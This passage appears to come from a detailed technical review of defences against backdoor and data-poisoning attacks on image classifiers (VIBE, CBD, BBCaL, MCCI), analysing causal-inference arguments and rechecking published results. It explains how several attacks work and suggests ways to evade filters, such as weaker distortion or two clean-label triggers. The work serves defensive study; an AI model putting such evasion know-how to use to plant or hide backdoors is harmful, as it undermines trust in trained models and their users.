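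These results are good evidence that VIBE can repair the labels of CIFAR-10. They also show why it helps to keep the stored labels as evidence. On CIFAR-100, VIBE classified only about 74% of clean test images correctly, far below the 95% accuracy of its pseudolabels. Part of that gap is the usual difference between training and test images, but VIBE can also use the stored labels, most of which are correct, where the classifier is unsure. How often the finished network classifies triggered test images correctly is still unknown.

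The class-only version can also show a defender what the attacker did. In one test, the attacker relabeled about 10% of the images in each class as another class. The learned corruption model reproduced this pattern, giving the false labels probabilities of 10% to 20%.

### Poisoning the features

VIBE's inference depends on the classifier recognising a patched parrot as a parrot. If poisoned features lower the classifier's estimate for "parrot" from 90% to 30%, the inferred probability is still 30% even when the corruption model correctly gives the stored label no weight.

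An attacker can cause this without changing any labels. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar et al., 2021) showed that adding a patch to a small part of the unlabelled data is enough to plant a backdoor. If the patch is on pictures of ships, one random crop of a picture may contain the patch and another may show mostly ship. Self-supervised training makes the two crops' features similar, so a patched picture of a cat may end up with features close to those of ships.

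Sabolić and colleagues could not reproduce that attack. They tested VIBE against CTRL, the attack from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), which hides its trigger in an image's frequencies. With SimCLR pretraining on CIFAR-10, VIBE had 84.5% clean accuracy and 26.8% attack success, compared with 51.4% and 30.6% for DBD. Their claim that VIBE defends against attacks on self-supervision is generous, since more than a quarter of triggered images still received the target label. Adding MIMIC, a method for removing backdoors from pretrained encoders, reduced attack success to 4.2% but also lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%.

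CTRL is also a fragile attack. It stopped working when Sabolić and colleagues saved the images in the standard 8-bit format. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger attack, which combines a triggered picture and a picture of the target class side by side in one image, so that random crops often pair one with the other. Chen, Gui and colleagues tested it with four pretraining methods on CIFAR-10, using about 2,500 poisoned images. They report this as 0.5% of the data, but it is 5% of CIFAR-10's training set. CTRL succeeded 11–22% of the time, the patch attack by Saha and colleagues 40–69%, and the new attack 73–86%. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, only 3–21% of triggered images were classified correctly using encoders poisoned with the new attack.

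These rates may not carry over to VIBE, because Chen and colleagues froze the encoder after pretraining, while VIBE's main version keeps training it. Neither paper tests the combination. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, turning off random cropping during pretraining reduced attack success from 82.3% to 0.9%, but it also reduced accuracy from 66.1% to 36.1%.

Sabolić and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. They optimised a faint trigger to move an image's self-supervised features towards the average of the target class. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time against ordinary training and less than 1% against VIBE. They report, without giving a figure, that VIBE assigned the poisoned images to their actual classes. The attack was not designed to distort the corruption model or the class shares.

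Downloading a pretrained encoder avoids pretraining on poisoned images, but the defender must trust its supplier. In *DSBA* (2026), the attacker is the supplier and builds a backdoor into the encoder before releasing it. Checking the encoder for backdoors may not help much, since *DEFUSE* (2026) notes that most detectors were designed for supervised models and work poorly on self-supervised ones.

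### Unequal classes

VIBE can learn the class shares instead of being given them, but the published settings let the shares change very little. VIBE multiplies an adjustable score for each class by 0.02 and turns the results into shares with a softmax. For one class to be twice as common as another, their scores must differ by about 35. With a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent can move a score by at most about 0.6 in 30,000 steps, so shares that start out nearly equal will stay that way.

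This does no harm in the published tests, because all four datasets have classes of equal or nearly equal size. But if ships make up 30% of a dataset and the plan gives them a share of 10%, it has to assign two thirds of the real ships to other classes, even without an attack. Traffic-sign datasets such as GTSRB have very unequal classes, and Sabolić and colleagues did not test VIBE on one. A defender would need a trustworthy estimate of the class shares for such a dataset, and can't get it by counting the stored labels, because the attacker has inflated the target class.

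### A separate filter for clean-label attacks

Correct labels do not stop a clean-label attack, so VIBE also runs a filter before training. It connects each image to its 50 nearest neighbours in the self-supervised feature space and divides the resulting graph into one more group than there are classes. If the group furthest from the others lies beyond a set distance, VIBE deletes it. The filter relies on the assumption that clean-label attacks must distort images heavily, which moves their features away from those of ordinary images.

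On CIFAR-10, the filter made a large difference.

| Clean-label attack | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| LC | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| SIG | 45.0% | 14.7% |
| CLBA | 89.3% | 14.1% |

ABL, ASD and CBD all kept SIG's success rate at or below 1.1%, so VIBE is not the best choice against every clean-label attack. But all three did much worse than VIBE against CLBA. An attacker might evade the filter by altering the images less, or by using two different clean-label triggers, since the filter deletes at most one group.

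### Later defences with related ideas

Some later defences also separate what an image shows from what its stored label or the suspect model indicates. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small side branch to the network during training. The branch learns the trigger more readily than the main network does, and the defender removes it afterwards. The branch plays a similar role to VIBE's corruption model, but it does not infer labels, and the stated goal is only to avoid the target label.

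*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) cites VIBE as one of the few defences that use vision-language models during training, but uses such a model at test time instead. Its method, PRISM, checks the suspect classifier's prediction against a separate model such as CLIP, which matches images with text. If CLIP gives the prediction too little support, PRISM uses CLIP's prediction instead. This could correct a backdoored classifier's predictions without access to its training data, provided that CLIP can recognise the image.

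Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues (2026) extended label repair to models that write text about images. In *BYORn*, they look for training responses that are implausible given the image and the prompt, and replace them with the model's own responses.

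## Causal explanations of why defences do not restore the original label

The defences so far try to give poisoned images better labels or to keep them out of training. Two research groups start from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same. They describe a backdoor as a misleading correlation between images and labels. If they are right, removing that correlation should both stop the attack and restore the original label.

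### Confounders and the do-operator

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and the rest are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug has no effect, and 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients die whether or not they take it. Yet 34% of the patients who took the drug die, compared with 16% of those who did not. The drug looks deadly because severity influences both who takes it and who dies. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder.

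P(death | drug) is the death rate among patients who happened to take the drug. P(death | do(drug)) is the rate if the hospital gave the drug to everyone, and the do-operator marks this difference. If the records include each patient's severity s, a formula known as the backdoor adjustment gives the answer:

P(death | do(drug)) = Σ P(death | drug, s) · P(s) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 25%

The rate without the drug is also 25%, so the apparent harm disappears. The formula's name has nothing to do with backdoor attacks.

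*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two conditions for using the formula. The recorded confounders must block every misleading path between cause and outcome, and every treatment must have some chance of occurring at every value of the confounders. The second condition, called positivity, fails if doctors give the drug to every severe patient and to no mild one, because the records cannot then be used to learn how mild patients respond to it.

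### The attack as a common cause

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, apply this reasoning to poisoned data. Their causal graph has three variables (the image, its label and the attack), with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

- image → label, because what an image shows normally determines its label
- attack → image, because the attacker adds the trigger
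- attack → label, because the attacker changes the label to the target

In their survey of causal methods, *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) justify the causal arrow from image to label by noting that annotators look at the image and then choose a label.

The attack is therefore a confounder. It opens a second path between image and label, running from the image back to the attack and then on to the label. For the patched cat, the direct path leads from the animal's shape to "cat", and the spurious path leads from the patch to "ship". A network trained to predict the stored labels uses any correlation that helps, so it learns both.

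Zhang and colleagues argue that a defender cannot apply the adjustment formula because the attack is hard to detect or measure, so they try to separate the two paths inside the network. Hu and colleagues adopt the same graph but apply the formula, giving the network a stand-in for the attack as an extra input.

### CBD: learning the trigger in order to avoid it

CBD, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, trains two networks, called here the trigger network and the main network. The defender keeps only the main network.

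The trigger network trains on the poisoned dataset for about five epochs and then stays fixed. Networks usually learn a trigger faster than ordinary features, so by then its loss on poisoned images is close to zero, but it has not yet learned the clean images well.

Let R be the trigger network's features for an image and Z the main network's. Training the main network should minimise

β · I(Z; image) − I(Z; label) + I(Z; R)

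Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another and is zero if they are independent. The formula rewards features that predict the label and penalises features that store needless detail about the image or overlap with the trigger network's features.

Mutual information is hard to calculate for a network's features, so CBD uses substitutes. A penalty on the size of Z replaces the β term, and a weighted classification loss replaces the label term. To reduce the overlap between Z and R, CBD trains a third network to classify whether a pair of features came from the same image, and trains the main network to make this impossible. If the main network succeeds completely, Z and R are independent.

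The weight of each image in the classification loss is

w = trigger network's loss / (trigger network's loss + main network's loss)

Suppose the patched cat with the label "ship" has a loss of 0.02 in the trigger network and 3 in the main network. Its weight is less than 1%, while a clean image of a half-hidden cat, with losses of 2 and 1, has a weight of 67%. The patched cat therefore has almost no effect on training, and nothing in the loss connects it with "cat". Recovering the correct label depends on what the network learns from clean cats and on whether Z ignores the patch.

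Complete independence would also have a cost. It implies that

I(Z; label) ≤ H(label | R)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the label that remains when R is known. The more the trigger network learns about real cats, the less the main network can learn about them, so the trigger network's training has to stop early. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger network may still learn some genuine features, and that the main network may lose useful information because of the independence requirement.

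With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CBD reduced average attack success across six attacks from 99.65% to 1.60%, with 87.00% clean accuracy. Average attack success was 1.82% on GTSRB and 0.91% on an ImageNet subset. Training took only 11% to 17% longer than usual. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attack success stayed below 9% for all four attacks tested, although clean accuracy under WaNet was only 70.43%.

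Zhang and colleagues measure attack success and clean accuracy, but not recovery of the original label. The best hint about it is a plot of the main network's features under the BadNets attack, in which poisoned images lie close to clean images of their original class.

They also chose β and how long to train the trigger network by checking accuracy on held-out parts of the training set. A real defender's held-out images would be poisoned too, so choosing settings this way would favour backdoored models.

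### What the adjustment formula gives for a patched cat

Let a = 1 when the attack is present and a = 0 when it is absent. For an image i, let Y be the list of probabilities of the classes. The ordinary prediction averages over the two possibilities:

E[Y | i] = Σ E[Y | i, a] · P(a | i)

By Bayes' rule, P(a | i) equals P(i | a) · P(a) / P(i), so

E[Y | i] = Σ E[Y | i, a] · [P(i | a) / P(i)] · P(a)

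Under the intervention do(i), someone sets the image to i whatever the attacker does. This doesn't change how often the attack occurs, so P(a | do(i)) is simply P(a). Once the image and the attack are both fixed, the label depends on them in the same way as before. The adjusted prediction is therefore

E[Y | do(i)] = Σ E[Y | i, a] · P(a)

The two formulas differ only by the factor in square brackets, which Hu and colleagues identify as the source of the bias. This factor measures how common an image is among attacked samples, or among clean ones, relative to how common it is overall.

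Suppose i is a patched cat. Its label is certain to be "ship" if the attack is present (a = 1), and assume it would certainly be "cat" if the attack were absent (a = 0). Patched cats occur only among attacked samples, so at 10% poisoning the bracket equals 10 for a = 1 and 0 for a = 0. The ordinary prediction therefore gives "ship" a probability of 10 × 0.1 = 1, or 100%. Without the bracket, the probability of "ship" is only 10%.

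| Quantity | 10% poisoning | 70% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction, E[Y \| i] | ship 100% | ship 100% |
| Adjusted prediction, E[Y \| do(i)] | cat 90%, ship 10% | cat 30%, ship 70% |
| Attack set to absent, E[Y \| i, a = 0] | cat 100% | cat 100% |

At 70% poisoning, the adjusted prediction favours "ship". This is correct for the scenario the formula describes, in which someone inserts the patched cat into the dataset while the attacker keeps relabelling 70% of all samples. A defender wants the label the cat would have with no attacker, which is in the last row of the table.

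Hu and colleagues also aim for that last row at test time, since they give their network the attack indicator of a clean image. Their adjustment theorem is a reason to include an indicator, but they recover the label from a different quantity.

### No patched cats without an attack

Every "cat" in that table depends on the assumption that a patched cat would be labelled "cat" without the attack. The poisoned dataset contains no evidence for this.

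CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats. An attacker who picks 5,000 images at random from the nine classes other than "ship" takes about 556 of the cat images. *Regression and Causality* (2020) suggests that, in simple settings, researchers can check positivity by tabulating the treatment against the confounder. Here the image is the treatment and the attack is the confounder.

| | Attack absent | Attack present |
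|---|---|---|
| Cat without the patch | 4,444, labelled "cat" | 0 |
| Cat with the patch | 0 | 556, labelled "ship" |

Positivity fails because two of the cells are empty. Hu and colleagues list positivity among the conditions of their theorem and explain in their appendix that violating it means conditioning on an event with zero probability. A patched cat in the absence of an attack is such an event. The cat's label could be "cat", "ship" or "frog" without changing the probability of anything in the dataset, so in D'Amour's terms the label is not identified. Collecting more data from the same source would not help, since the attacker relabels every image that gets the patch.

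*Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) studies the general form of this problem, where the confounder's value can be determined from the treatment, just as the presence of the patch can be determined from the image. It concludes that causal effects cannot be estimated in this setting without further assumptions.

One of their examples, adapted to the patched cat, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network's score for "ship" on pictures of cats is

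α · (attack indicator) + β · (patch visible in the image)

Both quantities are 1 for patched cats and 0 for the others, and the network fits the training data whenever α + β = 2. If α = 2 and β = 0, switching off the indicator reduces the score to zero, and the network recovers the cat label. If α = 0 and β = 2, switching off the indicator changes nothing, and the backdoor remains. These two networks and any mixture of them fit the training data equally well.

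The network's design and how it learns determine which one training produces. Hu and colleagues design their network to favour the indicator, but they acknowledge that they have no proof that it works this way.

Puli and colleagues also show that a substitute from the observed data can supply the missing answer if we add the assumption that the confounder affects the outcome only through its own input, and not through the traces it leaves in the treatment. For a picture of a cat with a patch, the substitute is the same picture without the patch, which has the label "cat". Their theorem covers smooth changes, so it applies to a pasted patch only by analogy.

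The assumption means that the patch does not change what the picture shows, which is hard to dispute when the patch covers nine pixels. This explains why "cat" is the right answer, but a trained network may still give a different one. A defender who does not know the trigger also cannot produce the unpatched picture.

An imperfect attack indicator can make things worse. If it misses 5% of the patched cats, about 28 images enter the otherwise empty cell for patched cats without an attack, all with the attacker's label, "ship". Correct relabelling would label these images "cat" instead.

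### Attacks that do not fit the graph

The graph describes poisoned-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the attacker picks ships because they are ships and leaves their labels unchanged. The label influences the attack rather than the other way round, so the attack is no longer a common cause of the image and the label. The dataset also contains no patched cats, with or without an attack. Both formulas are therefore undefined for a patched cat, because they condition on an image with zero probability.

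FLIP, a label-only attack, can succeed almost every time even though its causal graph contains no confounding. The attacker changes only the labels, so the graph has no arrow from the attack to the image and therefore no spurious path between image and label. The ordinary and adjusted predictions are then the same, but a network can still learn the backdoor from carefully chosen false labels.

Zhang et al. and Hu et al. both report good results against clean-label attacks, so their defences may work for reasons other than those the graph suggests.

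### Errors that lead away from the target label

The spurious path leads only to the target label, so confounding explains why a model gives triggered images that label, but not why a defended model labels a cat image with the trigger patch "frog" when frog is not the target.

Such errors explain the clearest failures of recovery. Under the ISSBA attack, ASD had low attack success and low recovery on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern on other data. On their ImageNet subset, attack success was 9.63% and recovery was 13.26%. On GTSRB, attack success was 3.51% and recovery was 6.41%, with 97.23% clean accuracy. Several other figures in the GTSRB comparison appear twice where they should be independent, which suggests copying errors, but the pattern for ASD matches the other datasets.

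On CIFAR-10, ABL recovered the correct labels of 85.03% of ISSBA-triggered images, close to its clean accuracy of 85.84%. The images therefore remain recognisable, and the problem lies in how ASD trains its model.

Hu and colleagues partly blame failures of this kind on isolation, because most older defences depend on separating poisoned samples from clean ones. Isolation errors matter, but a missed poisoned image keeps its target label and so pushes the model towards that label. ASD's attack success was low, so its isolation probably worked. A more likely cause is the next step, where many isolated images may get the same wrong pseudolabel. Counting how many triggered images are assigned to each wrong class would test this explanation.

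A different explanation applies to ABL. Its gradient-ascent step pushes the model away from the target label but not towards the correct one, so a patched cat could end up with any other label. Hu and colleagues' results show little sign of this. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL's average recovery was 78.89%, close to its clean accuracy of 80.63%. Ordinary training on clean cats seems to push the model towards the correct label.

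ABL did much worse on the ImageNet subset, where average recovery was 43.14%. Average attack success was 37.06%, so most of the images it failed to recover still received the target label. The unlearning was too weak in these tests, and the direction of the ascent step was not the main problem.

### The same defence with cropped and flipped images

Training details outside the causal graph can also determine whether a defence recovers labels. Hu and colleagues ran their main experiments without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering training images to make them more varied. In an appendix, they repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with random cropping and horizontal flipping but no other changes, and the results for CBD were very different.

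| Attack | Attack success without augmentation | With augmentation | Recovery without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.44% | 1.08% | 75.17% | 89.25% |
| Blend | 97.04% | 5.62% | 12.27% | 90.07% |
| WaNet | 60.27% | 29.67% | 36.78% | 74.79% |
| ISSBA | 13.99% | 91.02% | 15.50% | 5.76% |

Under the Blend attack, adding cropping and flipping took CBD from almost complete failure to recovering the original labels of as many triggered images as its clean accuracy of 89.95% would allow. These augmentations do not alter the causal graph, because the attacker still changes both the image and the label. Confounding alone therefore cannot explain why CBD failed without them.

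The results with augmentation are also closer to those of Zhang and colleagues, who used cropping, flipping and cutout (which blanks out part of each image) for every defence they tested. They reported 1.96% attack success for CBD under Blend. From the main comparison by Hu and colleagues alone, a reader would conclude that CBD cannot stop this attack.

Augmentation sometimes made CBD worse, raising ISSBA's success rate against it from 13.99% to 91.02%. A possible reason is that CBD works only if the trigger network learns the trigger within a few epochs, as Zhang and colleagues note when they discuss attackers who try to slow that learning. Cropping and flipping may disturb ISSBA's invisible pattern enough to delay it, and the main network could then learn the trigger later. Comparing the trigger network's loss on poisoned images with and without augmentation would show whether this happened.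 It is less clear why augmentation helped so much against Blend.

Chance may also account for part of these changes. Hu and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, and Abad and colleagues often got very different attack success rates when they ran the same defence repeatedly. But a 91-point shift under Blend, together with a result close to the one in CBD's own paper, is hard to explain by chance alone.

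Recovery changed less for the other defences. Averaged over the same four attacks, it rose from about 81% to 86% for DBD and from 66% to 74% for ASD, and stayed at about 82% for ABL. Older defences therefore recover most labels in many of these tests. The severe failures that need explaining are fewer, and they take different forms. In the augmented tests under ISSBA, CBD gave most triggered images the target label, while ASD gave about 72% of them some other wrong label.

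### Noise as an intervention at test time

In *BBCaL*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) extend the causal graph to cover a trained model classifying an image. They assume the defender sees only the image and the predicted label. They argue that a clean image gets its label through the direct path and a triggered image mainly through the spurious path, so clean and triggered images should react differently to an intervention on the image.

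BBCaL intervenes on an image by adding random noise to copies of it at seven increasing strengths. BadNets and Blend use the same trigger on every image, and this trigger still works on a noisy image, so the prediction stays at the target label until the noise is very strong. WaNet and ISSBA fit the trigger to each image, so a little noise makes it fail and changes the prediction. For clean images, the prediction usually changes at a noise level between these two extremes. BBCaL records the noise level at which the prediction first changes and rejects images for which this level is unusually low or high.

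Across nine attacks, BBCaL's average AUROC was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on both GTSRB and an ImageNet subset. SCALE-UP, an older detector that needs the same limited access, scored between 0.64 and 0.70. BBCaL's lowest score was 0.73, against an adaptive version of Blend on GTSRB.

BBCaL rejects triggered images without restoring their labels, but the causal account suggests a way to restore some of them. If slight noise breaks an ISSBA trigger, the new prediction should follow the direct path and return to the original label. The experiments measure detection, so they do not show how often this happens.

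The results are also compatible with a simpler explanation, that noise destroys delicate patterns but not strong ones. Another problem is that the test-time graph keeps a direct arrow from the attack to the prediction, although a trained network computes its prediction from the image alone. At test time the attacker adds a trigger but changes no label, so the attack can affect the prediction only through the pixels. For a backdoored network, the trigger patch is a real cause of the prediction "ship", even though it is unrelated to what the picture shows.

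A researcher who knows the trigger can measure this cause directly. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, which studies language models, compares a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger in the input. In every case it takes the margin between the model's raw scores for the target label and the original label, and it divides the total change in this margin into three parts:

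total change = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction

The trigger effect is the change that the trigger causes in the clean model, and the weight effect is the change that poisoning causes on clean inputs. The interaction is the further change that appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present. Suppose the clean model's margin is −8 on a clean input and −7.5 with the trigger added, and the poisoned model's margin is −7 on the clean input and +6 with the trigger. The total change is 14, of which the trigger alone accounts for 0.5, the changed weights alone for 1 and the interaction for 12.5.

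The researcher can add the trigger to any input, so all four combinations are available here, whereas the table of cats in the poisoned dataset had two empty cells. But the margin compares only two labels, so after a defence "cat" could score well above "ship" for a patched cat while "frog" scored higher than both. To measure recovery, a researcher must compare the score for "cat" with the highest score among the other classes.

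## Training with an attack indicator and switching it off

Hu and colleagues base a training method, Mind Control through Causal Inference (MCCI), on their causal analysis. It gives the network an extra input, the attack indicator, in which many triggers leave traces. If the network has learned to detect the trigger only from the indicator, replacing the indicator with one from a clean image switches the backdoor off.

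### Two networks and a substitute input

MCCI joins two networks. The main network is the model the defender wants to use, such as a ResNet-18, and it reads the image. A much smaller network reads the image's frequency spectrum. For each training image x with stored label ỹ:

1. The main network turns the image into a list of features, m(x).
2. A fixed formula converts the image into its spectrum, D(x), and the small network turns this into another list of features, a(D(x)).
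3. A final layer C takes both lists, joined end to end, and predicts a label.

Training adjusts all three parts together to minimise the average of

ℓ(C[m(x), a(D(x))], ỹ)

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss. Nothing in this loss marks the poisoned images, and MCCI never tries to isolate them. At prediction time, the defender keeps the image but swaps its spectrum for a clean one, s₀:

prediction = C[m(x), a(s₀)]

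The clean spectrum can be the average over a number of clean images (100 by default) or the spectrum of a single clean image.

With the patched cat, the small network should learn that traces of the patch mean "ship", while the main network learns what cats look like. Training can produce this split because a network stops learning from images it already classifies correctly. With ten equally likely classes, the error signal for the score of "ship" starts at 0.9. Once the small network has raised the probability of "ship" to 99.9%, the signal is only 0.001, which is too small to teach the main network much about the patch. The small network therefore has to learn the patch before the main network does.

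### What the spectrum contains

The spectrum comes from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It describes an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to abrupt ones (high frequencies). For a single row of N pixels, the strength of wave k is

X_k = w_k Σ xₙ cos[π(n + ½)k / N]

where n runs from 0 to N − 1 and w_k is a scaling constant. For an image, the transform does this both across and down. The table shows a smooth row of four pixels and the same row after a black-and-white trigger has replaced the last two.

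| Pixels | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 16 | 26 | −4.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 10, 12, 0, 30 | 26 | −9.8 | 14 | −13.3 |

The average brightness is the same, but the two highest frequencies are now strong. Natural photographs resemble the first row because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found strong high frequencies in images containing any of the triggers they examined. A small patch adds sharp edges, and blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels less alike, even when neither picture has unusual frequencies.

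They trained a detector on spectra of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. On average, it caught 98.5% of images with real triggers, although none of those triggers appeared in its training data. On traffic signs, it caught every image with a watermark trigger, but its overall accuracy of 93.96% implies that it also flagged about 12% of clean signs. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 63% of clean signs. The difference between clean and suspicious spectra therefore depends on the dataset, which is a reason to learn it from the defender's own data, as MCCI does.

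However, the transform is reversible, so the spectrum contains the entire image, including the cat, and not only signs of an attack. The small network could therefore learn to recognise cats while the main network learns the patch.

This also limits what the causal theory can explain. Anyone who has the image can calculate its spectrum, so the spectrum adds no information about the label:

E[Y | image, spectrum] = E[Y | image]

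For a patched cat, "ship" is the best prediction of the stored label on both sides of this equation. MCCI therefore depends on which network learns the trigger, and the adjustment formula does not determine that. To encourage the second network to learn it, Hu and colleagues make that network small and give it the spectrum, where they expect objects to be harder to recognise.

### How many labels it recovers

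The main comparison covers the five usual attacks and a sixth, TUAP, which adds one faint pattern computed to push most images towards the target class. The table gives recovery rates for DBD, the strongest older method on the ImageNet subset, and for both versions of MCCI.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: DBD | MCCI, average spectrum | MCCI, single spectrum | ImageNet subset: DBD | MCCI, average spectrum | MCCI, single spectrum |
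|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.5% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 75.6% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| Blend | 86.9% | 80.1% | 78.2% | 66.3% | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| WaNet | 77.2% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 63.3% | 60.2% | 69.6% |
| ISSBA | 78.4% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 57.7% | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| LC | 63.0% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 48.0% | 65.3% | 68.0% |
| TUAP | 83.0% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 43.4% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| Mean of the rows | 78.7% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 63.0% |

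The ImageNet means for MCCI differ from the published ones. The conference paper, in the copy in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, gives 65.28% for the average spectrum and 67.33% for the single one. DBD's published mean agrees with its rows, so the errors overstate MCCI's lead. MCCI is slightly behind DBD with an average spectrum and leads by 4 points, not 8, with a single spectrum.

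Both published means would be right if recovery under ISSBA were about 68% and 64%. One possible explanation is that Hu and colleagues changed the two ISSBA results without updating the means.

If the ISSBA results are correct, MCCI still has the problem it was designed to solve. With an average spectrum, attack success on the ImageNet subset was only 0.01%, but nearly 72% of triggered images got some other wrong label. The images were still recognisable, since DBD recovered the correct labels for 57.7% of them.

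On CIFAR-10, MCCI's lead over DBD comes mostly from LC, the clean-label attack. Across BadNets, Blend, WaNet and ISSBA, DBD recovered slightly more labels (81.5%) than MCCI with an average spectrum (80.2%). ABL's mean over all six attacks, 78.9%, was also close to MCCI's, but MCCI was more consistent, recovering at least 75% of labels under every attack on CIFAR-10.

MCCI's lead was clearer when Hu and colleagues trained every method with random cropping and flipping. Over the same four attacks, mean recovery was 92.0% for MCCI, 86.3% for DBD and 82.1% for ABL. Most developers use such augmentation, so this may be the more useful comparison. On GTSRB, MCCI's mean recovery was 93.8%, but the likely copying errors in that comparison make its lead hard to assess.

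MCCI also saves time by not training in several stages. The paper claims "24%−215% less training time" than older methods on CIFAR-10. A saving of more than 100% is impossible, so this probably means the older methods took 24% to 215% longer.

### Which network learned the trigger

If the small network learned the trigger, a poisoned image's spectrum should make the model classify even a clean image as the target class. Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving every image the average spectrum of poisoned images.

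| Attack | Clean images classified correctly | Triggered images given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10.27% | 100% |
| Blend | 10.35% | 100% |
| WaNet | 13.27% | 97.54% |
| ISSBA | 10.04% | 100% |
| LC | 19.67% | 94.02% |
| TUAP | 61.84% | 64.47% |

A model that assigned every image the target label would score 10% accuracy, so the spectrum almost completely determines the predicted label for BadNets, Blend and ISSBA. This is strong evidence about the split between the networks, because the clean images contain no trigger for the main network to detect.

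The control is much weaker under TUAP. At most 48% of clean images can have received the target label, compared with 64% of triggered images with the same spectrum, so the main network probably responds to part of this trigger itself. Using a clean spectrum still recovered about 85% of the labels.

A plot of the features under BadNets also suggests that the small network separates poisoned images from clean ones, while the main network places poisoned images near other images of their original class, even before the defender swaps the spectrum.

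This led Hu and colleagues to test a version that discards the small network after training. Training fits a weighted sum of the two networks' predictions to the stored label. On CIFAR-10, the main network alone recovered between 76% and 85% of labels, with a mean of 80.5%, and attack success never exceeded 3%. All five figures for WaNet are identical to those for TUAP, so one of these results may be a copying error. The other four results still show that the main network can recover labels without an indicator at prediction time.

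Zhu and colleagues' decoy branch, a similar design, needed extra losses to work. When they trained the branch and the main network together with only the ordinary classification loss, attack success still averaged 90.79% across five attacks. Adding four losses reduced the average to 0.48%. These losses keep the features and predictions of the branch and the main network different, hold the branch to what it has already learned, and steer the main network away from it.

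The two results need not conflict. In the decoy design, the branch reads the image instead of the spectrum, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the two parts' predictions, with weights based on their entropy E:

weight of main network = E(main) / [E(main) + E(branch)]

Once the branch has learned the patch, it predicts "ship" confidently, so its entropy is low. If E is 0.05 for the branch and 1.95 for the main network, the main network gets 97.5% of the weight. Training then pushes the main network to learn the patch too, unless another loss prevents it. MCCI has no such weighting rule. Still, the result shows that adding a small network does not always keep a trigger out of the main one. Training MCCI with the image in place of the spectrum would show how much the spectrum contributes.

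Hu and colleagues also poisoned between 5% and 70% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets. They report good results at every rate, with mean recovery of 81% and mean attack success of at most 2%. This fits the explanation that MCCI works by setting the indicator to "clean", since the adjustment formula would favour the attacker's label at 70% poisoning. The test covers only one attack, whose patch is easy to see in the spectrum.

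### Choosing the clean spectrum

On CIFAR-10, an average over five clean images worked about as well as an average over 100, and results varied little between single clean images chosen at random.

The images have to be clean. A defender who picks one at random from a dataset with 10% poisoning has a 10% chance of picking a poisoned one. Under BadNets, clean accuracy with a single poisoned spectrum was 10.03%. A defender would quickly notice that the model classified almost every image as a ship, which would reveal the target label. Under TUAP, accuracy was 39.92%, which might look like ordinary poor training.

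The choice mattered more when Hu and colleagues used a pretrained vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares.

| ViT on CIFAR-10, BadNets | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.45% | 97.00% | not given |
| MCCI, average spectrum | 84.21% | 0.00% | 75.31% |
| MCCI, single spectrum | 97.34% | 0.00% | 96.39% |

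The average spectrum lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, while the single spectrum did not lower it. This may be partly because the transform is linear, so averaging raw spectra gives the spectrum of the average image, and the average of 100 photographs is a blur unlike anything in the training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same substitution did little harm to ResNet-18's accuracy.

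With CLIP's image encoder and a dataset of fashion products, the choice of spectrum made little difference. Recovery was 92.02% with the average spectrum and 91.24% with the single one, and attack success was about 3% with both.

The third test used BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. The attacker wanted it to respond to triggered images with "I do not want to answer". Hu and colleagues measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower for answers to which the model assigns a higher probability. With a single clean spectrum, the negative log-likelihood was 0.25 for the correct answer to a triggered image and 3.71 for the attacker's answer. If these are averages per token (a word or part of a word), they correspond to typical token probabilities of about 78% and 2%.

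MCCI worked with larger networks in these tests, but all three used a square patch and added the backdoor during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues give the danger of poisoned pretraining data as one reason for their method, citing the roughly 400 million image-text pairs used for models such as CLIP, but they did not test MCCI in pretraining.

### A smooth trigger defeats the swap

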